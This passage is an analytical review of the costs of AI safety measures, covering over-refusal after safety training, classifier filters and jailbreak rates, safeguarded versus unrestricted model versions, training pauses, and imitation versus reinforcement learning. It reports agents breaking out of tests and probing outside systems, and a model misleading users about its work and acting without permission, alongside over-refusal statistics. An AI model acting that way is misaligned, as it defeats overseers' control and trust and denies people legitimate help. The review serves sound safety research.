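A model can keep its test scores and still become less useful, most clearly by refusing harmless requests that look dangerous. Xie and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 refused none of the harmless questions in a test of such refusals. After training on 1,000 examples from DirectRefusal or STAR-1, it refused about half of them. With R1-ACT, which also teaches the model to recognise when a request is acceptable, it refused 19%. Sun and colleagues saw false refusals rise from 4.7% to 47.7%. Adding harmless requests to the training brought them down to 22.3% but lowered the safety score by three points. False refusals matter for defence because security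 analysts need to ask questions that look dangerous, such as how a piece of malware works.

Training can also affect calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model is 70% confident in each of a hundred answers, about seventy of them are right. OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed that the pretrained model was very well calibrated on a subset of MMLU, and that later training made its calibration much worse but hardly changed its exam scores. Poor calibration would make it harder for a defender to decide which of a thousand security alerts to investigate.

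But other kinds of training also damage a model's ability to recognise the limits of its knowledge. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes several studies in which reasoning models were worse than ordinary ones at recognising questions that have no answer. Alignment training that targets this problem may help, because honesty includes admitting uncertainty.

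Alignment training may also make a model's output less varied. Robert Kirk and colleagues found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) that reinforcement learning from human preferences made a model's answers much less varied than fine-tuning on examples did. Xie and colleagues noticed a cruder version, in which models kept repeating stock refusals from their training data. Leike's measure of the alignment tax assumes that a developer can recover lost performance by using more computation. Loss of variety makes this harder, because sampling ten answers is of little use if they all make the same mistake.

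### When AI does the alignment research

Most of these studies equate alignment with refusing harmful requests. But *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten failures, including deception, power seeking, and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth), in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

The researchers in the title are AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent surveys the literature, writes a training method, and applies it to the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It then receives a safety score and tries again, for up to 48 hours. The agents may not copy answers from a stronger model. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a safety test the agents had never seen. One of the ten was concealing uncertainty, measured partly by calibration.

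A separate program disqualified any method that clearly reduced general knowledge, school mathematics or the ability to follow instructions. The winning methods preserved knowledge and mathematics fairly well. Knowledge scores stayed level or rose for eight of the ten failures, and mathematics scores for seven, though the method for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. But instruction-following got worse in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

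Those models still passed because, with only 200 test prompts, the program could not distinguish a drop from chance unless it exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops might be chance, but it would be surprising if all ten were. The search also gave the agents no reason to avoid such losses, since a method that lowered a model's result by 10 points scored as well as one that didn't lower it at all. Chen and colleagues accept that their check can rule out a collapse but not a smaller loss. A stricter check might have found methods with smaller losses, or shown that fixing these failures weakens the models.

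Human researchers struggled with the same trade-off. Chen and colleagues collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 people with experience in AI safety. For three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and earned a safety score above zero. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing the results, and the people could not.

Chen and colleagues also had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, the agent brought the model to 65% on an automated behavioural audit, using around 2,400 training examples. The released model, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the same ten failures. Still, the result suggests the development tax could fall a lot,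 at least for failures people already know how to measure.

### Would a frontier model lose as much?

Nearly all the large losses come from fine-tuning models of 32 billion parameters or fewer on about a thousand examples. Leading AI companies use far more elaborate training, and Bai and colleagues' early results suggest that larger models lose less. DeepSeek-R1's 1.3-point fall is consistent with that pattern, but it is one model and one test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other. The evidence supports that advice, since the same refusal examples lowered scores by 39 points with one training method and hardly at all with another.

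It is less clear whether these results extend beyond refusal. A defensive AI also has to behave well over long tasks when nobody is checking. LoRA protects reasoning because refusal needs only a simple change to the weights. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory implies that a low-rank change can't teach something much more complex than its rank allows. If trustworthy behaviour over long tasks is too complex for a low-rank change, developers would have to change more of the model, which would weaken the protection.

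Measuring the alignment tax on a frontier model would require a version that differs only in having had no alignment training, and companies don't normally publish results for such a version. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) tries to approximate this comparison using open models of 27 to 72 billion parameters. It creates "unaligned" versions by removing the single direction that controls refusal from each model's weights. This is a sensible way to test how much the refusal mechanism weakens a model while it is running. But if the original safety training also damaged the model's reasoning, removing the refusals afterwards wouldn't repair it, so both versions would share the damage and the comparison wouldn't detect it.

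## What do filters, refusals and delays cost?

Besides training a model to be safe, developers put filters around the finished model, restrict who can use its riskier abilities, and hold it back when it isn't ready. These safeguards don't change the model's weights, so they can't damage its reasoning as safety training sometimes does. But they use extra computation and time, and they block some useful answers.

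### How a filter works

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, such as harmful and harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The input classifier checks a request before Claude answers it, and the output classifier checks the answer as Claude writes it. After each fragment of text, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also cuts off more harmless ones.

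Anthropic trains the classifiers from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explaining high-school chemistry but not helping to purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes many examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers. The classifiers learn from these and from translated, reworded and disguised versions. To cover a new danger, the company can edit the rules and generate new examples.

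### What filtering costs

Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run Claude and raised its refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. With the classifiers, Claude refused more than 95% of the jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without them.

In over 3,000 hours of attacks on an earlier prototype, no one competing for the prizes of up to $15,000 got reasonably detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype that achieved this best-known result refused far more harmless requests than the later version, whose drawbacks were modest. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that participants in another public challenge did find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly all dangerous questions in a subject.

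Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the compute that filtering needs. They first built an "exchange classifier", which judges each answer together with the request that led to it but uses more compute. They then split the work into two stages. A test that uses little compute screens all traffic, and a classifier that uses more examines only what the test flags. The first test can raise many false alarms, because a false alarm leads only to a second check.

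In the final version, the cheap test is a linear probe. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers that represent the text so far. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*p*(harmful) = σ(*w*·ψ + *b*)

Here ψ is the list of numbers, *w* and *b* are values the probe has learned, and σ turns any total into a probability. The model has to produce ψ anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per fragment of text, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

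They had people attack each version of the system. A serious jailbreak in this table is one that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions:

| System | Computation (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
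| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to computation. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, the earlier overhead of 23.7% is equivalent to a delay of five to seven weeks, and an overhead of 1% is equivalent to a delay of about two days.

The saving in computation is large and clear, but the other improvements are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran the older design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so most of the drop can't be due to the new design. The final system's low jailbreak rate is based on one success in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, attackers would have succeeded 3.7 times on average, but by luck they would have succeeded once or not at all about 12% of the time.

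Attackers who get past a filter may still end up with a much weaker AI. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two jailbreaks affected Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. It fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. But the two results differ a lot, and a better jailbreak might preserve more of the model's ability.

### One model with and without safeguards

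In June 2026, Anthropic released the same model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have identical weights according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and work on building frontier AI. Mythos 5 goes to a small number of trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. Because both have had the same alignment training, comparing them shows how much performance is lost to the safeguards alone.

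When a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the app tells the user about the switch. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen to let the weaker model answer.

Anthropic published scores for both versions on four tests:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
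|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a desktop computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

The safeguards lowered scores very little on the first three tests. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of attempts and scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5, a loss of about 70% of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8. If the blocked attempts had been typical, the loss would have been about a fifth of that lead, or 1.1 points. Some of the difference between the actual and expected loss may be chance, since the test has 89 tasks. The classifiers may also have blocked the tasks where the stronger model helps most, or switching models partway through may have disrupted the work.

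Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the same arrangement. On a newer test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, Fable 5.1 55.8% and the weaker Opus 5 52.3%, according to Anthropic figures republished by the software company Vellum. The safeguards again removed more than half of Mythos 5.1's lead over Opus 5. Vellum attributes the gap between Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 to earlier, less precise cyber safeguards, so the current ones may lower scores less.

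The tax is far larger in security work. Anthropic didn't publish separate cybersecurity scores for Fable 5, because the classifiers triggered so consistently that its performance was nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. In one of the tests, a model has to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, for part of the Firefox browser with some of its usual protections removed. Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. If each attempt by Opus 4.8 had the same independent chance of success, it would need about 24 attempts to be as likely to succeed as Mythos 5 is in one. That is a tax of 2,300% if both models cost the same to run. The true figure could be higher, because Opus 4.8 may be unable to exploit some flaws however often it tries.

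The gap was much smaller when the models had to reproduce a known flaw from a description. Mythos 5 succeeded 83.8% of the time and Opus 4.8 succeeded 78.1% of the time. The safeguards therefore hinder a defender relatively little in reproducing known flaws, but a great deal in building an exploit.

Anthropic also tested these safeguards by building an AI attacker that tried to get other models to carry out short hacking tasks. The attacker succeeded on 57% of the tasks with Opus 4.8 and its ordinary safeguards, but on only 5% with Fable 5. A public competition attracted about 100,000 attempts against very similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

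The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, did better. Within a few hours its testers got Fable 5 to answer single questions about hacking, and in about two more days they sometimes got it to carry out several steps of an attack. They could not reliably get it to complete long tasks, though they were still trying when Anthropic released the model.

### Why refusals hurt defenders

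A working exploit lets a criminal break into a system, but it also lets the system's owner prove that a flaw is real and check that a repair works. A classifier judges the text and usually can't verify who wrote it or why. Anthropic deliberately blocks work that could be used for either attack or defense. OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced security tasks such as writing working exploits, according to *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* in the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт.

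Even an accurate filter can block mostly harmless exchanges, because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every million exchanges are harmful, and the filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. It blocks 95 harmful exchanges and about 500 harmless ones, so 84% of its blocks are mistakes. These mistakes probably affect mainly people whose work involves dangerous subjects. If such people account for 1% of exchanges and all of the mistakes, the filter blocks 5% of their exchanges, though the average user hardly notices it.

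The broader filters on Fable 5 seem to trigger much more often than this. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, says the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes catch harmless requests. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of biology questions that send users to Opus 4.8 "sometimes comically" broad. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully test Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker model. On one programming test, it did this every time.

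Over-refusal looks much rarer on Anthropic's standard test, where Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, whereas the small models described earlier refused up to half after crude safety training. But the test covers 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy, most of them unrelated to hacking or biology, and an answer from Opus 4.8 presumably doesn't count as a refusal. The result suggests that over-refusal by the model itself is close to solved, while the classifiers around it still block a lot of legitimate work.

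Attackers have ways around a refusal that defenders can't or won't use. They can look for a jailbreak, or switch to an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Anthropic also believes a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Filters are therefore most useful against amateurs, and do nothing against someone who already has their own equally capable model.

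### Exempting defenders

One solution is to give the unrestricted model to people the developer has vetted. Mythos 5 went first to the partners in Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for organisations that defend critical software. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes the biology safeguards on Mythos 5.1 for approved users. In September, the company planned to do the same for security work through its Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, is meant to let approved specialists use Astra to confirm vulnerabilities, analyse malware and develop ways to detect attacks.

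An approved defender loses little or no performance, but has to wait for approval. Defenders outside the programme bear the full loss, and there will be many of them, since no company can quickly check every hospital, water utility and volunteer who maintains free software. If an attacker needs only one weak point, protecting the largest organisations first leaves plenty of targets. Admitting people faster would help, but would also make it easier for an attacker to get in by posing as a defender.

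Anthropic has also begun to exempt certain tasks rather than certain people. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities. Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos 5.1, scans a customer's code and suggests repairs for a person to review. Any business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it without direct access to the model. This seems a promising way to reduce the burden on defenders, because the product gives them the strongest model's help with repairs without its ability to attack. However, the product can't help with every part of a defender's job, and criminals can also use Fable 5.1 to search published source code for flaws.

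More precise filters would reduce the need for exemptions, but they take time to build. Anthropic says it put robustness and coverage first and left improvements in precision for later so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner. Fable 5.1 wrongly blocks fewer requests than Fable 5 did at launch. Fable 5 therefore blocked some harmless requests that it would have allowed if Anthropic had delayed the launch to make the filters more precise.

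### Pauses and a shelved release

The clearest delays came in the summer and autumn of 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests or attacked outside systems. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, as Miranda (2026) reported in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August.

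Anthropic also said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. It still released Fable 5.1 the day after publishing that post, though the pause may have delayed later models.

A two-week delay uses up about a quarter of a two-month lead. If prices fall at the same rate as before, the delay is equivalent to needing 6% to 9% more computation, several times what Anthropic's newest classifiers add. This probably overstates the harm, because OpenAI could continue other work during the pause. The harm also depends on rivals, because a defender loses no ground to one that pauses for just as long.

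OpenAI's next pause began in September, when the company stopped training its most capable models. It said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). As far as is publicly known, it had not resumed by 7 October. OpenAI also introduced a new system for monitoring its agents and required engineers to use stricter protections during tests. Keeping a model's written reasoning readable enough for people to monitor could also make the model perform worse.

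OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). According to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, GPT-6.1 wrote better than earlier models and needed less help with multi-step tasks. But it was more likely than its predecessor to mislead users about what it had done, and it sometimes started work without permission or tried to use outside services when that might be unsafe.

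This is a rare case in which a developer had both a more capable model and a better-behaved one, and offered the public only the better-behaved one. The tax is everything that GPT-6.1 would have added to GPT-6 until OpenAI produces a replacement. OpenAI hasn't lost all of the work, because it plans to train the underlying model further with reinforcement learning and build new GPT-6 models from it. But it first wants to find out why the problems arose, and by 7 October it hadn't announced a new release date.

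## Are systems that imitate people weaker than systems trained to win?

Some proposals for safe AI would set developers back far more than a cancelled release, because they would give up the reinforcement learning that makes today's strongest models so capable. One proposal is to rely on imitative systems, which learn to produce what a person would have produced in the same situation. A pretrained text model is roughly this kind of system, although it imitates everyone who wrote its training text, including criminals.

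Systems that imitate people are easier to predict because we know roughly what people do. If a company's engineers would never respond to a break-in by attacking the intruder's entire country, a system that copies them accurately won't either. Reinforcement learning doesn't give this assurance, since it reinforces whatever scores well, including strategies no person has tried. But even a perfect imitator is only as safe as the people it copies, and a real one will make mistakes, especially in situations those people never faced.

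The case against imitation is that a system which does what its demonstrators would do presumably can't do better than they can.

### What happened in Go

The board game Go provided an early test. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how Google DeepMind built its program AlphaGo. The researchers first trained a network on 30 million positions from human games, until it predicted the human's next move 57% of the time. Then they had versions of the network play one another and used reinforcement learning to make moves that led to wins more likely. The resulting network beat the imitative one in more than 80% of games.

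Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained AlphaGo Zero through self-play, starting from random moves and using no human games. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. They also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. The imitator predicted human moves more accurately and played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explain that the program was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

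Human data was still useful, though. AlphaGo Master used the same kind of reinforcement learning but also learned from human games, and it reached a rating of 4,858 against AlphaGo Zero's 5,185. (A player 200 points ahead wins about 75% of the time.) Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength also came from search, exploring possible continuations before each move. Without search, its network was rated only 3,055. In the original AlphaGo, the network trained to imitate people worked better inside the search than the stronger network trained by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues think this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

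Go is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning because the rules determine who won and a computer can easily play millions of games. A defensive AI could practise finding software flaws in much the same way, but nobody can run millions of realistic takeover attempts to see which defences work.

### How an imitator can beat its demonstrators

A system that imitates people can outperform them without having better ideas than they do. Suppose a system is as good as a competent security engineer but works ten times as fast. A thousand copies would do the work of 10,000 engineers. This would help greatly with checking a large amount of code, which is easy to divide up, but less with a problem that none of the engineers could solve. A hostile AI can run many copies too, so speed and numbers don't inherently favour the defender.

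A model that learns from many people can also be better than any one of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict the next move in online chess games. One trained only on games between players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. The first two both reached a rating of about 1,500. A player rated 1,500 would expect to score more than 90% of the points against someone rated 1,000.

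This happened only when Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely moves. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move about as often as the players did, so its results are an average of theirs and can't exceed the best player's. Near zero, it almost always plays the most common move, as if the players had voted. If 40% of players find the best move in a position and the rest split evenly among six blunders, the model finds the best move about 40% of the time at a temperature of 1 and almost always near zero.

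Voting doesn't remove mistakes that most players share. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 got no better than those players, probably because their moves were less varied. Zhang and colleagues show that a model can outperform the people it imitates, but they stress that they have no evidence of a model finding solutions beyond a human expert's reach.

Paul Christiano's proposal, iterated amplification, tries to raise the ceiling much further, to whatever a person could do with a very large, patient staff. A person facing a hard question, such as whether a software update is safe to install, breaks it into smaller questions, gives them to copies of an imitative model, and combines the answers. The developer then trains a new model to imitate the person and the copies working together, so that it can answer in one go what previously took all of them. The person can use copies of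 this new model to tackle harder questions, and the process repeats.

Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei made a version of this work in 2018, but on simple algorithmic problems that divide neatly, and some problems may not divide that way. Errors also accumulate when an answer depends on many steps. If each of 100 steps is 99% reliable and nobody catches the mistakes, the answer is right only 37% of the time.

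### Choosing the best of what a person might do

Another way to get more from an imitator is to have it suggest many actions and choose a good one. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out how much less safe this is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, picks at random from the best fraction *q* of the things a person might do.

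Let γ(*a*) be the probability that a person would take action *a*. The quantilizer ranks actions by how well it expects them to score, and keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to *q*. It then picks one of these, with probability

*Q*(*a*) = γ(*a*) / *q*

and never picks any of the others. Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm an action does, which is zero or more. No action has become more than 1/*q* times as likely, so

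expected harm = Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ γ(*a*) *c*(*a*)

The sum on the right is the expected harm from simply imitating the person. This guarantee is attractive because it holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought to measure.

If *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of an ordinary imitator. A one-in-a-million chance of disaster could rise to one in 10,000. Best-of-100 sampling closely approximates this quantilizer. An action can be chosen only if it is among the 100 that the imitator suggests, so its probability also rises at most 100-fold.

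The increase would be much smaller if harmful actions scored no better than others. But in MIRI's example, the trades that crash the market may well be among the most profitable, so the worst case is plausible.

The guarantee gets weaker as the task gets harder. Suppose a fraction *p* of the things a person might do would solve a problem, and a fraction *h* would cause a disaster. A quantilizer is certain to solve the problem only if *q* is no larger than *p*, which allows a chance of disaster of up to *h*/*p*. If *h* is one in a million and *p* is one in a hundred, that limit is one in 10,000. If *p* is also one in a million, the limit is 100%, so there is no guarantee. A quantilizer is therefore reassuring only for tasks where people succeed far more often than they cause disasters, and it would be little use for finding a defence that almost no person would think of.

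The risk also multiplies when the system makes many separate choices. Ten decisions in a row with *q* = 0.01 could make a harmful sequence 100¹⁰ times as likely. Applying the method once to a complete plan limits the factor to 100, but then the system gets a plan from the best 1%, which may not be the best one.

### What reinforcement learning adds

In 2025, DeepSeek gave an example of what imitation leaves out. It applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, rewarding correct answers, and reported that the score of the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model may have gained a great deal of new ability, or it may have become better at finding answers it could already produce occasionally.

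Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was right. They compared pretrained "base" models with versions that had been through reinforcement learning. One of their base models was Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. Its scores on two sets of mathematics problems were:

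| Stage of training | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 34.5% | 96.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 74.4% | 97.2% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 450 steps | 76.3% | 95.4% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning more than doubled the scores for a single attempt, but the base model matched or beat the trained one when each had 256 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model eventually solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved.

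With so many attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's working on the hardest AIME problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, made models more efficient without teaching them new ways to reason.

They also found that training a model on the written reasoning of a stronger model did extend its range. This is imitation too, so imitation doesn't inherently produce weak systems. But the stronger model was DeepSeek-R1, which got much of its strength from reinforcement learning. A system that copies it no longer has the advantage of doing only what a person might have done.

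### The replies

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the trained models had learned to solve new problems and forgotten how to solve others. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answers. Developers typically sample eight answers to each training problem. If one in eight is right, 256 attempts are almost certain to include a correct answer, so more practice on that problem can't improve the 256-attempt score. The extra practice does make the model's answers less varied, which makes it less likely to solve other problems.

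Chen and colleagues tracked problems that a base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. The researchers then designed a method that concentrates on problems the model hasn't yet solved. It raised the 256-attempt score on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30, but had almost no effect on that score in three other tests. Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a problem was out of reach, since a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving it on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

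Other work suggests that both sides are right under different conditions. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a proof that the base model overtakes the trained one if and only if training does enough damage on very hard problems that the base model occasionally solves. This would reconcile Yue and colleagues' results with a study in which longer training kept the trained model ahead. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing abilities but may produce new behaviour near the edge of what a model can do. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) is closer to Yue and colleagues, finding that training changes which answers a model gives but leaves its internal representation of arithmetic errors much the same.

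### Missing ability or costly search?

On all four of Chen and colleagues' mathematics tests, the base model needed between two and four attempts to match what standard reinforcement learning achieved in one. The tax on doing without reinforcement learning is therefore an estimated 100% to 300%, or a delay of roughly four to ten months if prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year. Choosing the best of four answers also raises expected harm at most fourfold. So on short problems with a reliable way to check the answer, extra attempts can close most of the gap, and a defender could afford them.

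These are small models, however, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's improvement was much larger. The base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had also learned from mathematics written by an earlier AI, so it wasn't imitating only people.

On long tasks, needing many more attempts amounts to being less able. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If reinforcement learning raises the reliability of each step from 90% to 99%, the chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake rises from about 1 in 38,000 to 37%. The imitator can already do each step, but it would need almost 14,000 times as many attempts to do as well, which corresponds to a delay of four to six years. Choosing from that many attempts would also make the quantilizer's guarantee almost useless.

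An imitator does much better if something can check each step. At 90% reliability, it would then need only about 111 attempted steps to complete a 100-step task. Checking each step is the most promising route for a defender who wants to avoid reinforcement learning, and amplification depends on something similar. But many steps in a long task, such as deciding which part of a network to investigate first, have no quick check. In that kind of work, unreliability limits an imitator in practice as much as a lack of ability would.

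## Are systems without goals weaker than agents?

An imitator may still act, since it does whatever a person would have done. A more cautious design only answers questions, and people decide what to do with the answers. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this design in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of the organisation that later became MIRI. He called it "tool AI" and gave Google Maps as an example. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and it has no goal that tricking the user into taking a particular road would serve. A user who doesn't like the route can ask for another.

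Karnofsky argued that a tool and an agent both work out which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. The tool then describes that action to a person, while the agent carries it out. Programmers can separate choosing an action from carrying it out in nearly all modern software, so he thought they could run even a very advanced AI as a tool. He expected such a tool to be extremely useful and far safer than an agent.

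A tool can still do harm through its advice. Its summary of a plan might leave out a drawback that matters to people, and users tend to check its advice less as they come to trust it. *Tools want to become agents* adds that if someone asks a powerful AI tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the plan may well be to let the AI do the work itself, because it is the most capable resource that person has.

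### Why agents might win

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, replied to Karnofsky in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He makes one argument about economics and another about intelligence, and they have different implications for defence.

The economic argument for agents is that people slow the machine down. If a person accounts for half the time a trading program needs to make a decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of its decisions. In general, if human approval takes a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast (Amdahl's law).

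People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. Gwern writes that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but from around 2007 the humans' mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided the games.

Gwern's argument about intelligence is that learning involves choices, such as which examples to study, how long to think about a problem, and which experiment to run. Suppose an engineer wants to know which of 1,000 successive versions of a program introduced a flaw. Testing the middle version, then repeatedly halving the remaining range, finds the answer in about ten tests. Testing versions at random would usually take hundreds. He cites a similar theoretical result, in which choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error rate of *ε* from roughly 1/*ε* to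 roughly log(1/*ε*).

Some data may not exist until a system acts. Random movements of a robot arm almost never pick anything up, so a system can learn little about gripping from a recording of them. Records of human work have gaps too, because people avoid the worst mistakes, so the records don't show what those mistakes lead to. This matters for defence, since nobody has a record of a large attack by a superhuman AI.

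Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions. He acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof also concerns the best possible agent, but a defender has to choose among agents it can trust.

The economic argument seems the more serious one for a defender. Many of the choices that improve learning don't require a goal in the outside world. A ten-line script can do the halving search, and today's chatbots already select which parts of a text to focus on. Real experiments are harder to replace, but people can run them and add the results to the training data. This is slower, and how much the delay matters depends on how quickly the field changes.

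### Many limited services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for nanotechnology, suggested a different way to do without a general agent. He expects AI to develop into many separate services, each with a limited task, including some that help build others. A company might use one service to search its code for flaws, another to write fixes and a third to test the fixes. None of them needs a long-term goal, and Drexler thinks designers can prevent them from colluding. According to Gwern's summary, Drexler expects narrow tools to outcompete agents economically despite the advantages of agency.

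This would remove some of the waiting, because services can pass work to one another. But attackers can combine the same services into an agent. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that anyone who can build an aligned general AI, from tools or otherwise, can probably use the same methods to build a misaligned agent. Drexler himself doesn't dismiss the danger from agents. In a passage quoted there, he describes their importance as "assumed, not debated".

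### Scientist AI

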